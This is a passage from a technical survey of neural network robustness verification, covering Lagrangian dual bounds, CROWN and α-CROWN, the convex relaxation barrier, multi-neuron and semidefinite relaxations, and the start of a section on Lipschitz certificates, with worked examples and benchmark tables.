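For any real input, the true pre-activations and outputs satisfy all the equations, so every mismatch is zero and the relaxed objective equals the true violation, whatever the multipliers are. The relaxed problem maximises over all these points and many others that no input can produce, so its maximum is at least as high as the true one. This property, called weak duality, means that a bad choice of multipliers can loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid.

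The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. For fixed z and x, the relaxed objective is a linear function of the multipliers. The bound is the maximum of these linear functions over all z and x, so it is convex in the multipliers, and every local minimum is a global minimum. The problem also has no constraints, because a multiplier on an equation can be positive or negative.

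Convexity also shows that unequal multipliers can't improve on 0.5 in the example. Swapping μ1 and μ2 leaves the bound unchanged, because flipping the sign of x2 swaps the two neurons. By convexity, the average of the two settings, which has equal multipliers, gives a bound at least as low.

Dvijotham and colleagues search with a subgradient method. A subgradient generalises the gradient to functions with corners, and here it consists of the mismatches at the maximising point. In the example, both multipliers start at zero, and both neurons reach their maxima at z = 2. All inputs tie, and choosing the centre (0, 0) makes both mismatches 2. Subtracting 0.125 times the mismatch moves the multipliers to −0.25 and the bound to 1.0. The maximising input now has x1 = 1, and with x2 = 0 both mismatches are 1. A step of 0.25 then reaches the optimum, whereas a step of 0.5 would overshoot to −0.75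 and raise the bound to 2.0. That bound would still be valid, and the program can keep the lowest one it has found.

The method is therefore "anytime", meaning that a user can stop it after any step and still have a valid bound. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that most methods based on linear programming give a valid bound only if they solve the problem to optimality. For certification, the search can stop as soon as the bound falls below zero.

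### The problem for a single neuron

For an unstable ReLU, the maximum of μz − λ·ReLU(z) is the largest of three numbers:

μl, 0, (μ − λ)u

These are the values at the lower bound, at the corner and at the upper bound. For a stable neuron the function is a straight line, so the two ends are enough.

For a sigmoid σ(z), the maximum is at an end of the range or at a point where the derivative is zero. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so such a point satisfies μ = λσ(1 − σ). Since σ(1 − σ) is never more than ¼, there is no such point unless μ/λ lies between 0 and ¼. The solutions are

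σ = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2, z = ln(σ/(1 − σ))

With λ = 1 and μ = 0.16, for example, σ is 0.2 or 0.8 and z is about −1.39 or 1.39. For z between −3 and 3, the maximum is about −0.42, at z = −1.39. The paper's final formula for the sigmoid omits the conversion from σ to z, although its derivation includes it. A program that follows the printed formula would test z = 0.2 and z = 0.8 instead, find a maximum of about −0.47, and could report a bound that is too low to be valid.

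The same approach works for tanh and max pooling. For other activation functions, a program can divide the range into short pieces and bound μz and −λφ(z) separately on each. The result is always an upper bound, and it approaches the exact maximum as the pieces shrink. CROWN requires a valid pair of lines for each activation function, whereas the dual requires only the maximum of a function of one variable, or an upper bound on it.

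Without pre-activation bounds on z1, ReLU(z1) + μ1·z1 would grow without limit in at least one direction for every value of μ1, and the dual bound would be infinite. Tighter pre-activation bounds also give a tighter dual bound. In the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, where the small network's hidden inputs have narrower ranges, multipliers of −0.5 give a bound of about −0.09, the same certificate as the linear bound. If the attacker can instead change only one of the two inputs, by at most 1, the hidden inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the same multipliers give −0.5, the exact answer.

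Interval propagation gives initial limits. The program can tighten them by running the dual twice on every hidden neuron, as CROWN does with its backward pass, and then repeat the main computation. Two runs per neuron take a lot of compute, but the program can stop each one after a few steps because every intermediate bound is valid.

### Guarantees for one hidden layer

In general, nobody can tell in advance how far the dual bound is from the true maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues prove two theorems, separate from the dual, about a special case in which verification has a known accuracy. They assume a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, and perturbations within an ℓ2 ball. The activation function's derivative must change at a limited rate, which allows tanh and the sigmoid but not the ReLU.

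Their Theorem 3 gives an exact method for small balls. Let ν be the length of the gradient of the violation at the original image, and let L be a limit on how fast this gradient can change with the input. If ε is less than ν/(2L), the following iteration converges to the worst input in the ball:

next x = x0 + ε · (gradient at the current x) ÷ (its length)

Each step goes from the image to the edge of the ball in the direction of the latest gradient. This is very similar to an ordinary gradient attack, but the ball is so small that the gradient can't change direction enough to lead the steps away from the worst input. The theorem's upper bound on the distance to the worst input is multiplied by εL/(ν − εL) at each step, a factor of 1/3 at half the permitted radius.

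If tanh replaces the ReLUs in the small network, the violation is tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2) − 2.5. Its gradient at (0, 0) is (2, 0), so ν = 2. The slope of tanh changes at a rate of at most 0.77, so L is about 1.54 and the permitted radius is about 0.65. For ε = 0.5, the first step goes to (0.5, 0), and later steps stay there. The worst violation is therefore 2·tanh(0.5) − 2.5, or about −1.58, so the input is robust.

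Theorem 4 covers any radius, but its result is approximate and it requires the activation function to have a bounded third derivative. The method replaces the violation with its second-order Taylor expansion around the image, which is quadratic. Efficient algorithms can maximise a quadratic exactly over an ℓ2 ball, though the problem is hard over many other sets. The approximation error is at most κε³, where κ depends on the output weights, the size of the third derivative and the cube of the length of each hidden neuron's weight vector. In the tanh example, κ is about 1.89. For ε = 0.5, the quadratic approximation gives −1.5 with an error of at most 0.24, so the violation is certainly below −1.26.

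According to the paper, these assumptions are strong and the results don't apply directly to most practical networks. But the theorems show that some cases of verification are easy despite the hardness results, at least when the ball is small and the activation function is smooth.

### A dual that needs only a backward pass

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) derives a different dual for ReLU networks. It first replaces each unstable ReLU with the triangle enclosed by its upper line and the lines z = 0 and z = y, where y is the neuron's input and z its output. This turns the problem into a linear programme, whose constraints are then given multipliers. Many of the constraints are inequalities, whose multipliers can't be negative, and equations link the multipliers of neighbouring layers. An arbitrary choice of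 multipliers would break these conditions and so wouldn't give a valid bound.

They avoid this by computing the multipliers backwards from the output, which amounts to the backward pass of the previous section. Only the slopes α of the lower lines remain free, and any values between 0 and 1 give a valid bound.

Wong and Kolter fix α at Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), instead of optimising it, so the two methods compute the same bound from the same pre-activation bounds. The bound for the small network uses only upper lines, so α has no effect, and one pass gives the dual optimum, a margin of −0.5. The fixed slope is a poor choice in other cases, such as the earlier example of a margin of ReLU(y) with y between −1 and 3, where it gives −0.75 instead of the exact 0.

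Unlike optimising the multipliers of Dvijotham and colleagues, optimising α is not a convex problem, because the slopes of one layer multiply coefficients that already contain the slopes of later layers. A search can therefore get stuck before it finds the best bound, but the bound it has reached is still valid. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the search used by the verifier α-CROWN, which repeatedly moves the slopes along the gradient of the certified bound and resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

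A single pass can still give much tighter bounds than intervals. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, using an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05. The true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. A simple layer-by-layer method bounded that output between −11.68 and 13.47, while their relaxation closely followed the true set of outputs. With larger balls, more neurons became unstable and the relaxation grew much looser.

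The bound also has a derivative with respect to ε, so they find the certified radius with Newton's method, in five or six steps per image. For an ordinary MNIST network, the radii of correctly classified images were around 0.007. At ε = 0.1, such a network had an error of 82% under PGD and a certified error of 100%. Their much better results came from networks they had trained to suit the bound (see "How close certified error comes to attack error, and at what cost").

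### Test-set results and their cost

Dvijotham and colleagues computed certified error in the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared it with the attack error of a search based on L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients. They focused on tanh and sigmoid networks, because for ReLU networks their dual has the same optimum as a linear programme already in use (see "The limit of neuron-by-neuron relaxations, and tighter ones"). They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of a test image and a rival class.

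On the networks with smooth activations, the certified error was close to the attack error for perturbations of up to about 2 grey levels, or 0.008 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the robust error is known fairly precisely in that range. An earlier semidefinite method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang gave an informative bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. Their method works only for networks with a single hidden layer. It computes one bound for each pair of classes and reuses it for every image, which saves time but probably makes the bound looser for any particular image.

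The researchers then tested deeper networks that they had trained on attacked images. They believed their CIFAR-10 result was the first certified error below the trivial 100%, but they described the model's quality as "rather poor". They acknowledged that other groups had reached better certified errors at larger radii, such as 0.1 (about 26 grey levels), by training networks for a particular verifier. Their verifier doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it can assess an existing classifier.

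With nine rival classes and a time limit of 300 seconds for each, one image can take 45 minutes, and a test set of 10,000 images can take about 312 days on one machine. A real run should take less. Images that are already misclassified, or that an attack has already caused to be misclassified, need no verification. The search against a rival stops when the bound falls below zero. If time runs out for one rival, the image cannot be certified and the program can skip the other rivals. The images are also independent, so 100 machines could finish even the worst case in just over three days.

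Bunel and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting the problem differently. They keep each layer of activations together with the linear layer that follows it and attach multipliers only to the requirement that neighbouring blocks agree on their shared values, which leaves fewer multipliers to optimise. They prove that for ReLU networks the old and new duals have the same best bound, and that the new dual's bound is at least as tight when both use the same μ. Wong and Kolter's bound corresponds to one fixed setting of the new multipliers.

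Their experiments also show that early stopping can be useful inside a larger search. They used the bounds in branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases by fixing neurons on or off. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images, with one rival class per image and a one-hour limit. The results for the deepest of three networks were as follows.

| Method for the bounds | Mean time | Unsolved after one hour |
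|---|---|---|
| Commercial linear-programming solver | 3,007 s | 54.0% |
| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 509 s | 9.6% |
| Best solver of Bunel and colleagues | 385 s | 6.8% |

The dual methods ran on a graphics processor and handled 200 cases at once, while the commercial solver ran on one ordinary processor and handled them one at a time. The hardware accounts for part of the difference, but the paper treats this as a fair advantage because the dual methods consist of the same operations as a neural network and so suit this hardware. Newer verifiers still use multipliers. For example, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives its bounds by attaching them to the constraints of a relaxed problem.

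### Training a network to predict the multipliers

The search for multipliers starts from scratch for each image, although similar images probably need similar multipliers. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains a second network, the verifier, to predict them. The verifier takes as input the true label and the classifier's neuron values for the unaltered image. Putting the predicted multipliers into the dual formula gives a bound.

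Weak duality makes the bound valid even though a neural network's predictions of the multipliers are only approximate. A poor prediction can lose some certificates but can't create a false one. This would not work directly for multipliers that have to satisfy constraints, because an approximate prediction could violate the constraints. *Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming* (2024) applies the same principle outside network verification, using a model to predict multipliers for combinatorial problems.

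The classifier and the verifier network are trained together. The loss adds a term that grows with the bound on the violation to the usual classification loss. Training therefore improves the predicted multipliers and makes the classifier easier to certify. On MNIST, the certified error was close to the attack error, and verification took 15 milliseconds per test image, or two and a half minutes for 10,000 images. This time is not directly comparable with the 312 days, because this classifier was trained to be easy to verify. For convolutional networks trained only on attacked images, the method did not produce a certified error below 100%.

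They also compared three designs for the verifier network. The simplest always outputs zeros, which amounts to interval propagation. The direct design predicts each layer's multipliers from that layer's values alone. The backward-forward design passes information down through the layers and up again before predicting the multipliers. The table gives certified errors, with PGD attack errors in brackets. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

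| Data and ε | Zeros | Direct | Backward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.00% (3.08%) | 4.44% (2.87%) | 4.72% (3.07%) |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 45.92% (38.03%) | 42.93% (35.98%) | 41.52% (33.14%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 72.21% (69.32%) | 70.79% (67.68%) | 71.36% (68.05%) |

Predicted multipliers gave a lower certified error than zeros on all three datasets, but attack error fell as well. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the two errors was 2.9 percentage points with zeros and 3.1 with the direct design, so the improvement seems to come from a more robust classifier rather than a tighter bound. A separate classifier was trained for each bound, and training can evidently adapt a classifier even to interval bounds. Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds alone and reported better certified results than more sophisticated methods.

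## The limit of neuron-by-neuron relaxations, and tighter ones

On the small network, CROWN and the Lagrangian dual both give a lower bound of −0.5 on the worst margin, although the true value is 0.5. More computing time would not improve this bound, because both methods relax each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input, and the best relaxation of that kind gives −0.5 here. Tighter methods use information about several neurons, or about all the inputs of one neuron.

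### The triangle relaxation

Take an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output h = ReLU(z). Its graph consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners. Three inequalities describe it:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third limit is CROWN's upper line. Its lower line, a·z, is a weighted average of the first two limits, so it is weaker than the two together.

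If a verifier replaces every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation and keeps the equations of the linear layers, all the constraints are linear for an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 ball. Minimising the margin is then a linear programme, and its minimum is a lower bound on the true margin.

In the small network, the minimum is at x = (1, 0). Both hidden neurons have input 1 there and should output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5. The bound is therefore 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

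The linear programme can still give a tighter bound than CROWN, because it keeps both lower limits where CROWN has to use a single slope. For the extra neuron with input h1 + h2 − 1, the linear programme includes h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, so it gives the exact lower bound of −1, whereas CROWN's rule gave −3.

### Why faster or cleverer solvers can't beat it

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that no method can do better than this linear programme if it encloses each activation between a convex function below and a concave one above, over a given range of inputs. For a ReLU, the triangle is the tightest such enclosure.

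CROWN, Fast-Lin, and Wong and Kolter's method all belong to this family. They choose a single line per neuron greedily, so their bound can fall short of the linear programme's optimum but never exceed it. Salman and colleagues show that the dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum, provided that the enclosing functions have limited slopes, so solving the dual does not give a tighter bound.

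The limit also applies to the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, even though that dual starts from the original network and contains no triangles. For fixed multipliers, it maximises a linear function of z and h over each neuron's graph. A linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, and all three corners of the neuron's triangle lie on the graph, so replacing the graph with the triangle would leave the dual bound unchanged. The three candidates from the previous section, μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u, are the values at those corners. The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh, step functions and max pooling over separate patches, with the smallest convex enclosure of each in place of the triangle.

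These comparisons assume all the methods use the same pre-activation bounds. Narrower bounds give a smaller triangle and a better optimum. To get the family's best result, a verifier has to solve two linear programmes for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before it solves the one for the margin.

### How much the best relaxation gains

Salman and colleagues ran this full procedure to find out whether the barrier matters in practice. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. They covered MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained normally, trained on PGD-attacked images, and trained using Wong and Kolter's bound.

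The table gives results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, under ℓ∞ perturbations. The PGD column gives the attack error. The exact solver uses a 0/1 variable for whether each ReLU is on or off, with a time limit of one hour. Where it ran out of time on some images, the table gives only a range for the robust error. The last two columns are certified errors.

| Training | ε | Test error | PGD | Exact solver | Linear programme | Wong and Kolter |
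|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On attacked images | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
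| For the bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For the bound | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| For the bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| For the bound | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

For the network trained on attacked images at ε = 0.1, the linear programme lowers the certified error from 71% to 62%. But the exact solver shows that the robust error is at most 34%, so at least 27 points of the 62% come from the relaxation, not the network. With ordinary training at ε = 0.03, the relaxation accounts for at least 17 points. Even a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained on attacked images at ε = 0.1, has a certified error of 60% under the linear programme and a robust error of at most 31%.

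On the networks trained for Wong and Kolter's bound, the exact solver solved every image, and the linear programme's bound was within 3 percentage points of the true robust error. From ε = 0.2 upwards, this bound was closer to the true error than PGD's estimate was. However, the networks for those radii also misclassify at least 16% of unaltered images, which makes the tight bound less useful.

A second experiment compared distances instead of error rates. For ten images from each dataset, the researchers found the largest ε that each method could certify and the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded. On MNIST, the PGD distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance for networks trained normally or on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained to optimize the bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all the networks. Ten images per dataset is a small sample,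 and PGD can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the attack may account for part of the gap. The comparison with the exact solver is stronger evidence that the relaxation itself is very loose.

Salman and colleagues attribute the loss of tightness to three causes. The relaxation treats the inputs of a layer's neurons as if they could vary independently within their ranges. Loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in later ones. Every unstable neuron also adds relaxation error, which branch and bound can remove by treating the neuron's on and off cases separately.

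### Optimising the slopes and the intermediate bounds

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which uses gradients to search over the slopes of CROWN's lower lines. With fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give the same optimum as the linear programme. Like the dual methods, α-CROWN runs well on a graphics processor.

α-CROWN can also exceed the linear programme, because it doesn't keep the pre-activation bounds fixed. Each of these bounds comes from its own backward pass and therefore has its own slopes. Changing them moves l and u, which changes the upper lines in later layers and finally the margin. A linear programme takes l and u as given constants and can't improve them.

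The extra neuron in the small network shows the effect. Let y = h1 + h2 − 1 and h3 = ReLU(y), and let the margin be 0.5 + h1 + h2 − h3. The true worst margin is 0.5, at the centre of the ball, where all three neurons output 0. CROWN's rule bounds y between −3 and 2, so the upper line for h3 is 0.4(y + 3). At the centre, y is −1, so h3 can be as high as 0.8 under this bound. A linear programme built on these bounds therefore gives a margin of −0.3.

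If the slopes of h1 and h2 fall to 0 in the pass that bounds y from below, that bound rises from −3 to −1. The upper line becomes ⅔(y + 1), which is 0 at the centre, and the worst margin becomes 0.5. (Using the interval bound for y, as Tang does, would also work in this example.)

α-CROWN is still subject to the barrier, because a verifier that solved a linear programme for every hidden neuron, as in the 22-CPU-year experiment, would get pre-activation bounds at least as tight as α-CROWN's. The advantage is over the faster and more common arrangement, in which a fast method supplies the pre-activation bounds and a linear programme bounds only the margin. The description of alpha-beta-CROWN in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) gives this advantage as the reason the program does not use a linear-programming solver to tighten its bounds.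 Xu and colleagues report that replacing the linear programmes in a basic exact search with their method made the search about 30 times faster.

### Constraining several neurons jointly

To get past the barrier, a verifier can use the fact that the inputs of different neurons depend on the same pixels. A ReLU equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value, so in the small network, with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

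h1 + h2 = ½(z1 + z2) + ½(|z1| + |z2|) = x1 + ½(|z1| + |z2|)

The two triangles in effect let |z1| and |z2| both reach 2 at the same time, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2. But |z1| + |z2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is at most 2, and the possible pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond inside the square given by their separate ranges. On the diamond, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, and the worst-case margin is 0.5, the exact answer.

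Simply adding |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 to the linear programme would change nothing, since the equations for z1 and z2 already imply it. The gain comes from relaxing the two ReLUs together over the diamond, which produces a new inequality that contains both outputs:

h1 + h2 ≤ ½(z1 + z2) + 1

The triangles give the same inequality with 2 in place of 1.

kPoly, a verifier that Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019, derives such inequalities for groups of k neurons in the same layer. It encloses the group's inputs in a shape with flat sides, such as the diamond. Each of the 2^k on/off patterns cuts out a piece of that shape on which all k outputs are linear, and the method computes a convex set that contains all the pieces. The work grows quickly with k, so the groups have to be small. PRIMA, a successor from 2022, computes the convex sets approximately, which allows more groups and other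 activation functions.

Doing this for the whole network can take more computation than it saves. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) select only two or three neurons at a time from one layer and use ordinary single-neuron lines for the rest. To choose them, they adapt a rule that exact verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. Each chosen neuron has a weight of 1, −1 or 0 in an inequality, and at least two weights must be nonzero. This gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, the program computes a limit for every on/off pattern and keeps the weakest limit, which is valid for all the patterns.

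They replaced the first round of bounds in Marabou, an exact verifier, with this method and tested it on 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks. The time limit was just under four hours per question.

| First round of bounds | Questions solved | Mean time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint bounds for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

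The means cover different sets of questions, so the counts are the safer comparison. The third method is Shmuel and Katz's own implementation, not kPoly or PRIMA, which might be faster. It solved more questions than the selective method on one network with multiplication and softmax layers, with all 36 solved in a mean of 6,485 seconds, against 29 in a mean of 54 seconds. Plain DeepPoly was often fastest on easy questions, because the tighter bounds weren't needed.

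### Stronger inequalities for a single neuron

A verifier can also get past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle relates a neuron's output only to z, the weighted sum of its inputs, so it doesn't account for which inputs produced that sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relates the output directly to all the inputs, each with its own lower and upper limit.

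Let the neuron have weights w_i, and let L_i be the end of input i's range at which w_i·x_i is smallest and U_i the other end. Choose a set I of inputs, and let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at L_i and the others at U_i. If ℓ(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when one more input k joins the set, then

h ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − L_i) + ℓ(I) · (x_k − L_k)/(U_k − L_k), with the sum over the inputs in I

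These inequalities, together with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the input limits, describe the smallest convex set that contains all the neuron's input-output pairs over its input box, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron over that box can be tighter.

For h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) in the small network, the two such inequalities are h1 ≤ x1 + 1 and h1 ≤ x2 + 1. The upper side of the triangle, ½(x1 + x2) + 1, is their average and therefore weaker. For h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the inequalities are h2 ≤ x1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding h1 ≤ x2 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which again yields the exact margin of 0.5.

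A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of these inequalities, too many to list. But given a candidate solution, an algorithm can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use this algorithm in two verifiers. OptC2V solves the triangle programme, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron and solves again, three times in all. FastC2V avoids linear programmes. It runs a DeepPoly backward pass, follows the worst input forwards through the relaxed network, replaces each violated upper line with the strongest inequality, and repeats the backward pass.

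They tested both on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, in the ℓ∞ norm. The table shows four of their seven sets of results, converted to certified errors, with mean times per image in brackets.

| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST, large convolutional, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, small convolutional, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 84.0% (0.7 s) | 74.1% (5.6 s) | 34.8% (7.4 s) | 64.1% (2.8 s) |
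| FastC2V | 72.1% (8.7 s) | 60.8% (57 s) | 30.9% (16 s) | 61.0% (15 s) |
| Triangle programme | 79.9% (51 s) | 69.3% (2,825 s) | 25.7% (25 s) | 62.7% (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 57.1% (137 s) | 47.2% (3,451 s) | 22.9% (102 s) | 60.2% (105 s) |
| kPoly | 55.9% | 49.4% | 26.4% | 60.1% |
| Attack error | 15.8% | 8.9% | 16.9% | 51.8% |

FastC2V had a lower certified error than the triangle programme on six of the seven networks and took less time on all of them. The exception was the large convolutional network, which had been trained to be certifiable. FastC2V uses only one upper and one lower line per neuron, so well-chosen lines can give a lower certified error than the full triangle.

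OptC2V and kPoly reach similar errors. The mean times reported for kPoly range from 40 seconds to 8 minutes, on different hardware. kPoly uses dependence between neurons in a layer, while OptC2V uses the separate inputs of one neuron, so combining them might give tighter bounds than either method alone. On the deep MNIST networks, certified error remains about 40 percentage points above attack error, which leaves room for improvement. At 3,451 seconds per image, OptC2V would take about 400 days to process a full test set of 10,000 images on one machine.

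### Semidefinite relaxations and ℓ2 balls

All these methods use linear inequalities. Semidefinite relaxations also use products of neuron values. A ReLU satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, which together determine h exactly for a given z. The relaxation replaces each product, such as h² or hz, with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Any combination of the new variables that would be a square if they equaled the products they replace must then be nonnegative.

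The small network shows what such squares can prove. Write s = h1 + h2 and t = h1 − h2. Adding h1² = h1·z1 and h2² = h2·z2 gives

½(s² + t²) = x1·s + x2·t

Since (x2 − t)² can't be negative, x2·t is at most ½(x2² + t²), and therefore

s² ≤ 2·x1·s + x2²

In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, x1 and x2² are at most 1, so s² ≤ 2s + 1 and s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This gives a lower bound of about 0.09 on the margin, which certifies the input, though the true margin is 0.5. In the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, x2² is at most 1 − x1², so the inequality becomes (s − x1)² ≤ 1. Then s ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, and the margin is at least 0.5, which equals the true margin. The relaxation can represent the ℓ2 ball exactly because the ball is defined by a limit on a sum of squares.

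In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced a semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks with several layers, following their earlier method for a single hidden layer. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron. Tang cites a proof that the semidefinite relaxation can be exact for one layer and an argument that it probably isn't for several.

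The main obstacle is the time and memory required. The matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, and the running time grows roughly with the cube of their number, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the time by about eight. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues reduced the memory requirements and used accelerator hardware, but *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still describes semidefinite methods as prohibitively slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons.

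Chiu and colleagues keep CROWN's backward pass and use the semidefinite relaxation only to improve its lines. CROWN's original lines must be valid throughout the box formed by the neurons' separate ranges. If the true set is an ℓ2 ball in n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for an MNIST image. Lines that also hold at these corners, which are outside the ball, can be up to √n times too loose.

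Solving the semidefinite problem for one layer by hand gives a formula with a single new parameter λ. For inputs z within distance ρ of a centre c0, output weights c and any slopes g,

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½(λ(ρ² − ‖c0‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ)

where φ_i is the smallest of c_i − g_i − λ·c0_i, g_i + λ·c0_i and 0, and λ is positive. In the small network with an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the hidden inputs fill a disc of radius √2 around 0. With c = (−1, −1), CROWN's slopes g = (−½, −½) and λ = ½, the formula gives h1 + h2 ≤ ½(z1 + z2) + 1. CROWN's own lines have √2 in place of the 1, so the constant is √2 times too large, the full factor of √n for two neurons. The margin rises from about 0.09 to the exact 0.5.

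A tighter relaxation can greatly reduce the certified error of a large network. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, α-CROWN gave a certified error of 97.5%, while SDP-CROWN gave 36.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. Two verifiers that add an exact search to α-CROWN got no lower than 94%. A crude bound from the sizes of the weight matrices reached 52.5% almost instantly (see "Certificates from Lipschitz constants and random noise").

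That crude bound works because the developers had trained the network to change its output slowly as the input changes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that SDP-CROWN is much weaker on networks without such training. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses this in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which can be far wider in some directions. The 2026 method keeps the tilted shape and optimises the slopes g, which SDP-CROWN takes from α-CROWN. The exact version would need a large semidefinite constraint, so the method uses a stricter condition that compares each diagonal entry of a matrix with the sizes of the other entries in its row. This condition takes far less work to check, and the bound remains valid.

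The table gives certified errors in the ℓ2 norm, with mean times per image in brackets. The first network is the one trained to change slowly. SDP-CROWN took less time on it in the 2026 experiments than the 73 seconds above.

| Network and ε | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image method | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large, slow-changing, 8/255 | 97.5% (11 s) | 36.5% (39 s) | 33.5% (8 s) | 27.5% |
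| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 97% (2 s) | 58% (8 s) | 31% (10 s) | 2% |
| MNIST, trained on attacked images, 0.25 | 100% (2 s) | 67% (8 s) | 9.5% (4 s) | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 95% (2 s) | 65.5% (7 s) | 48.5% (21 s) | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacked images, 32/255 | 99.5% (3 s) | 91% (8 s) | 60.5% (25 s) | 36.5% |

On the MNIST network trained on attacked images, the certified error falls from 67% to 9.5%, so most of SDP-CROWN's 67% came from its loose ellipsoids. On the last network, the certified error is still 24 percentage points above the attack error. Adding an exact search cuts that network's certified error to 51%, at 49 seconds per image.

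## Certificates from Lipschitz constants and random noise

The verifiers in the earlier sections have to analyse the network separately for every image, whereas a Lipschitz constant can be computed once and reused for all of them. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two inputs a distance t apart never differ by more than L·t. If an image has margin m against a rival class, and the margin as a function of the input has Lipschitz constant L, then a perturbation smaller than m/L cannot reduce the margin to zero. The certified radius is the smallest m/L over all the rivals, and computing it takes one run of the network.

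### Why the product of layer norms is loose

When a network applies its layers one after another, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The ReLU has constant 1, so a network of linear layers and ReLUs has the product of its spectral norms as a valid constant.

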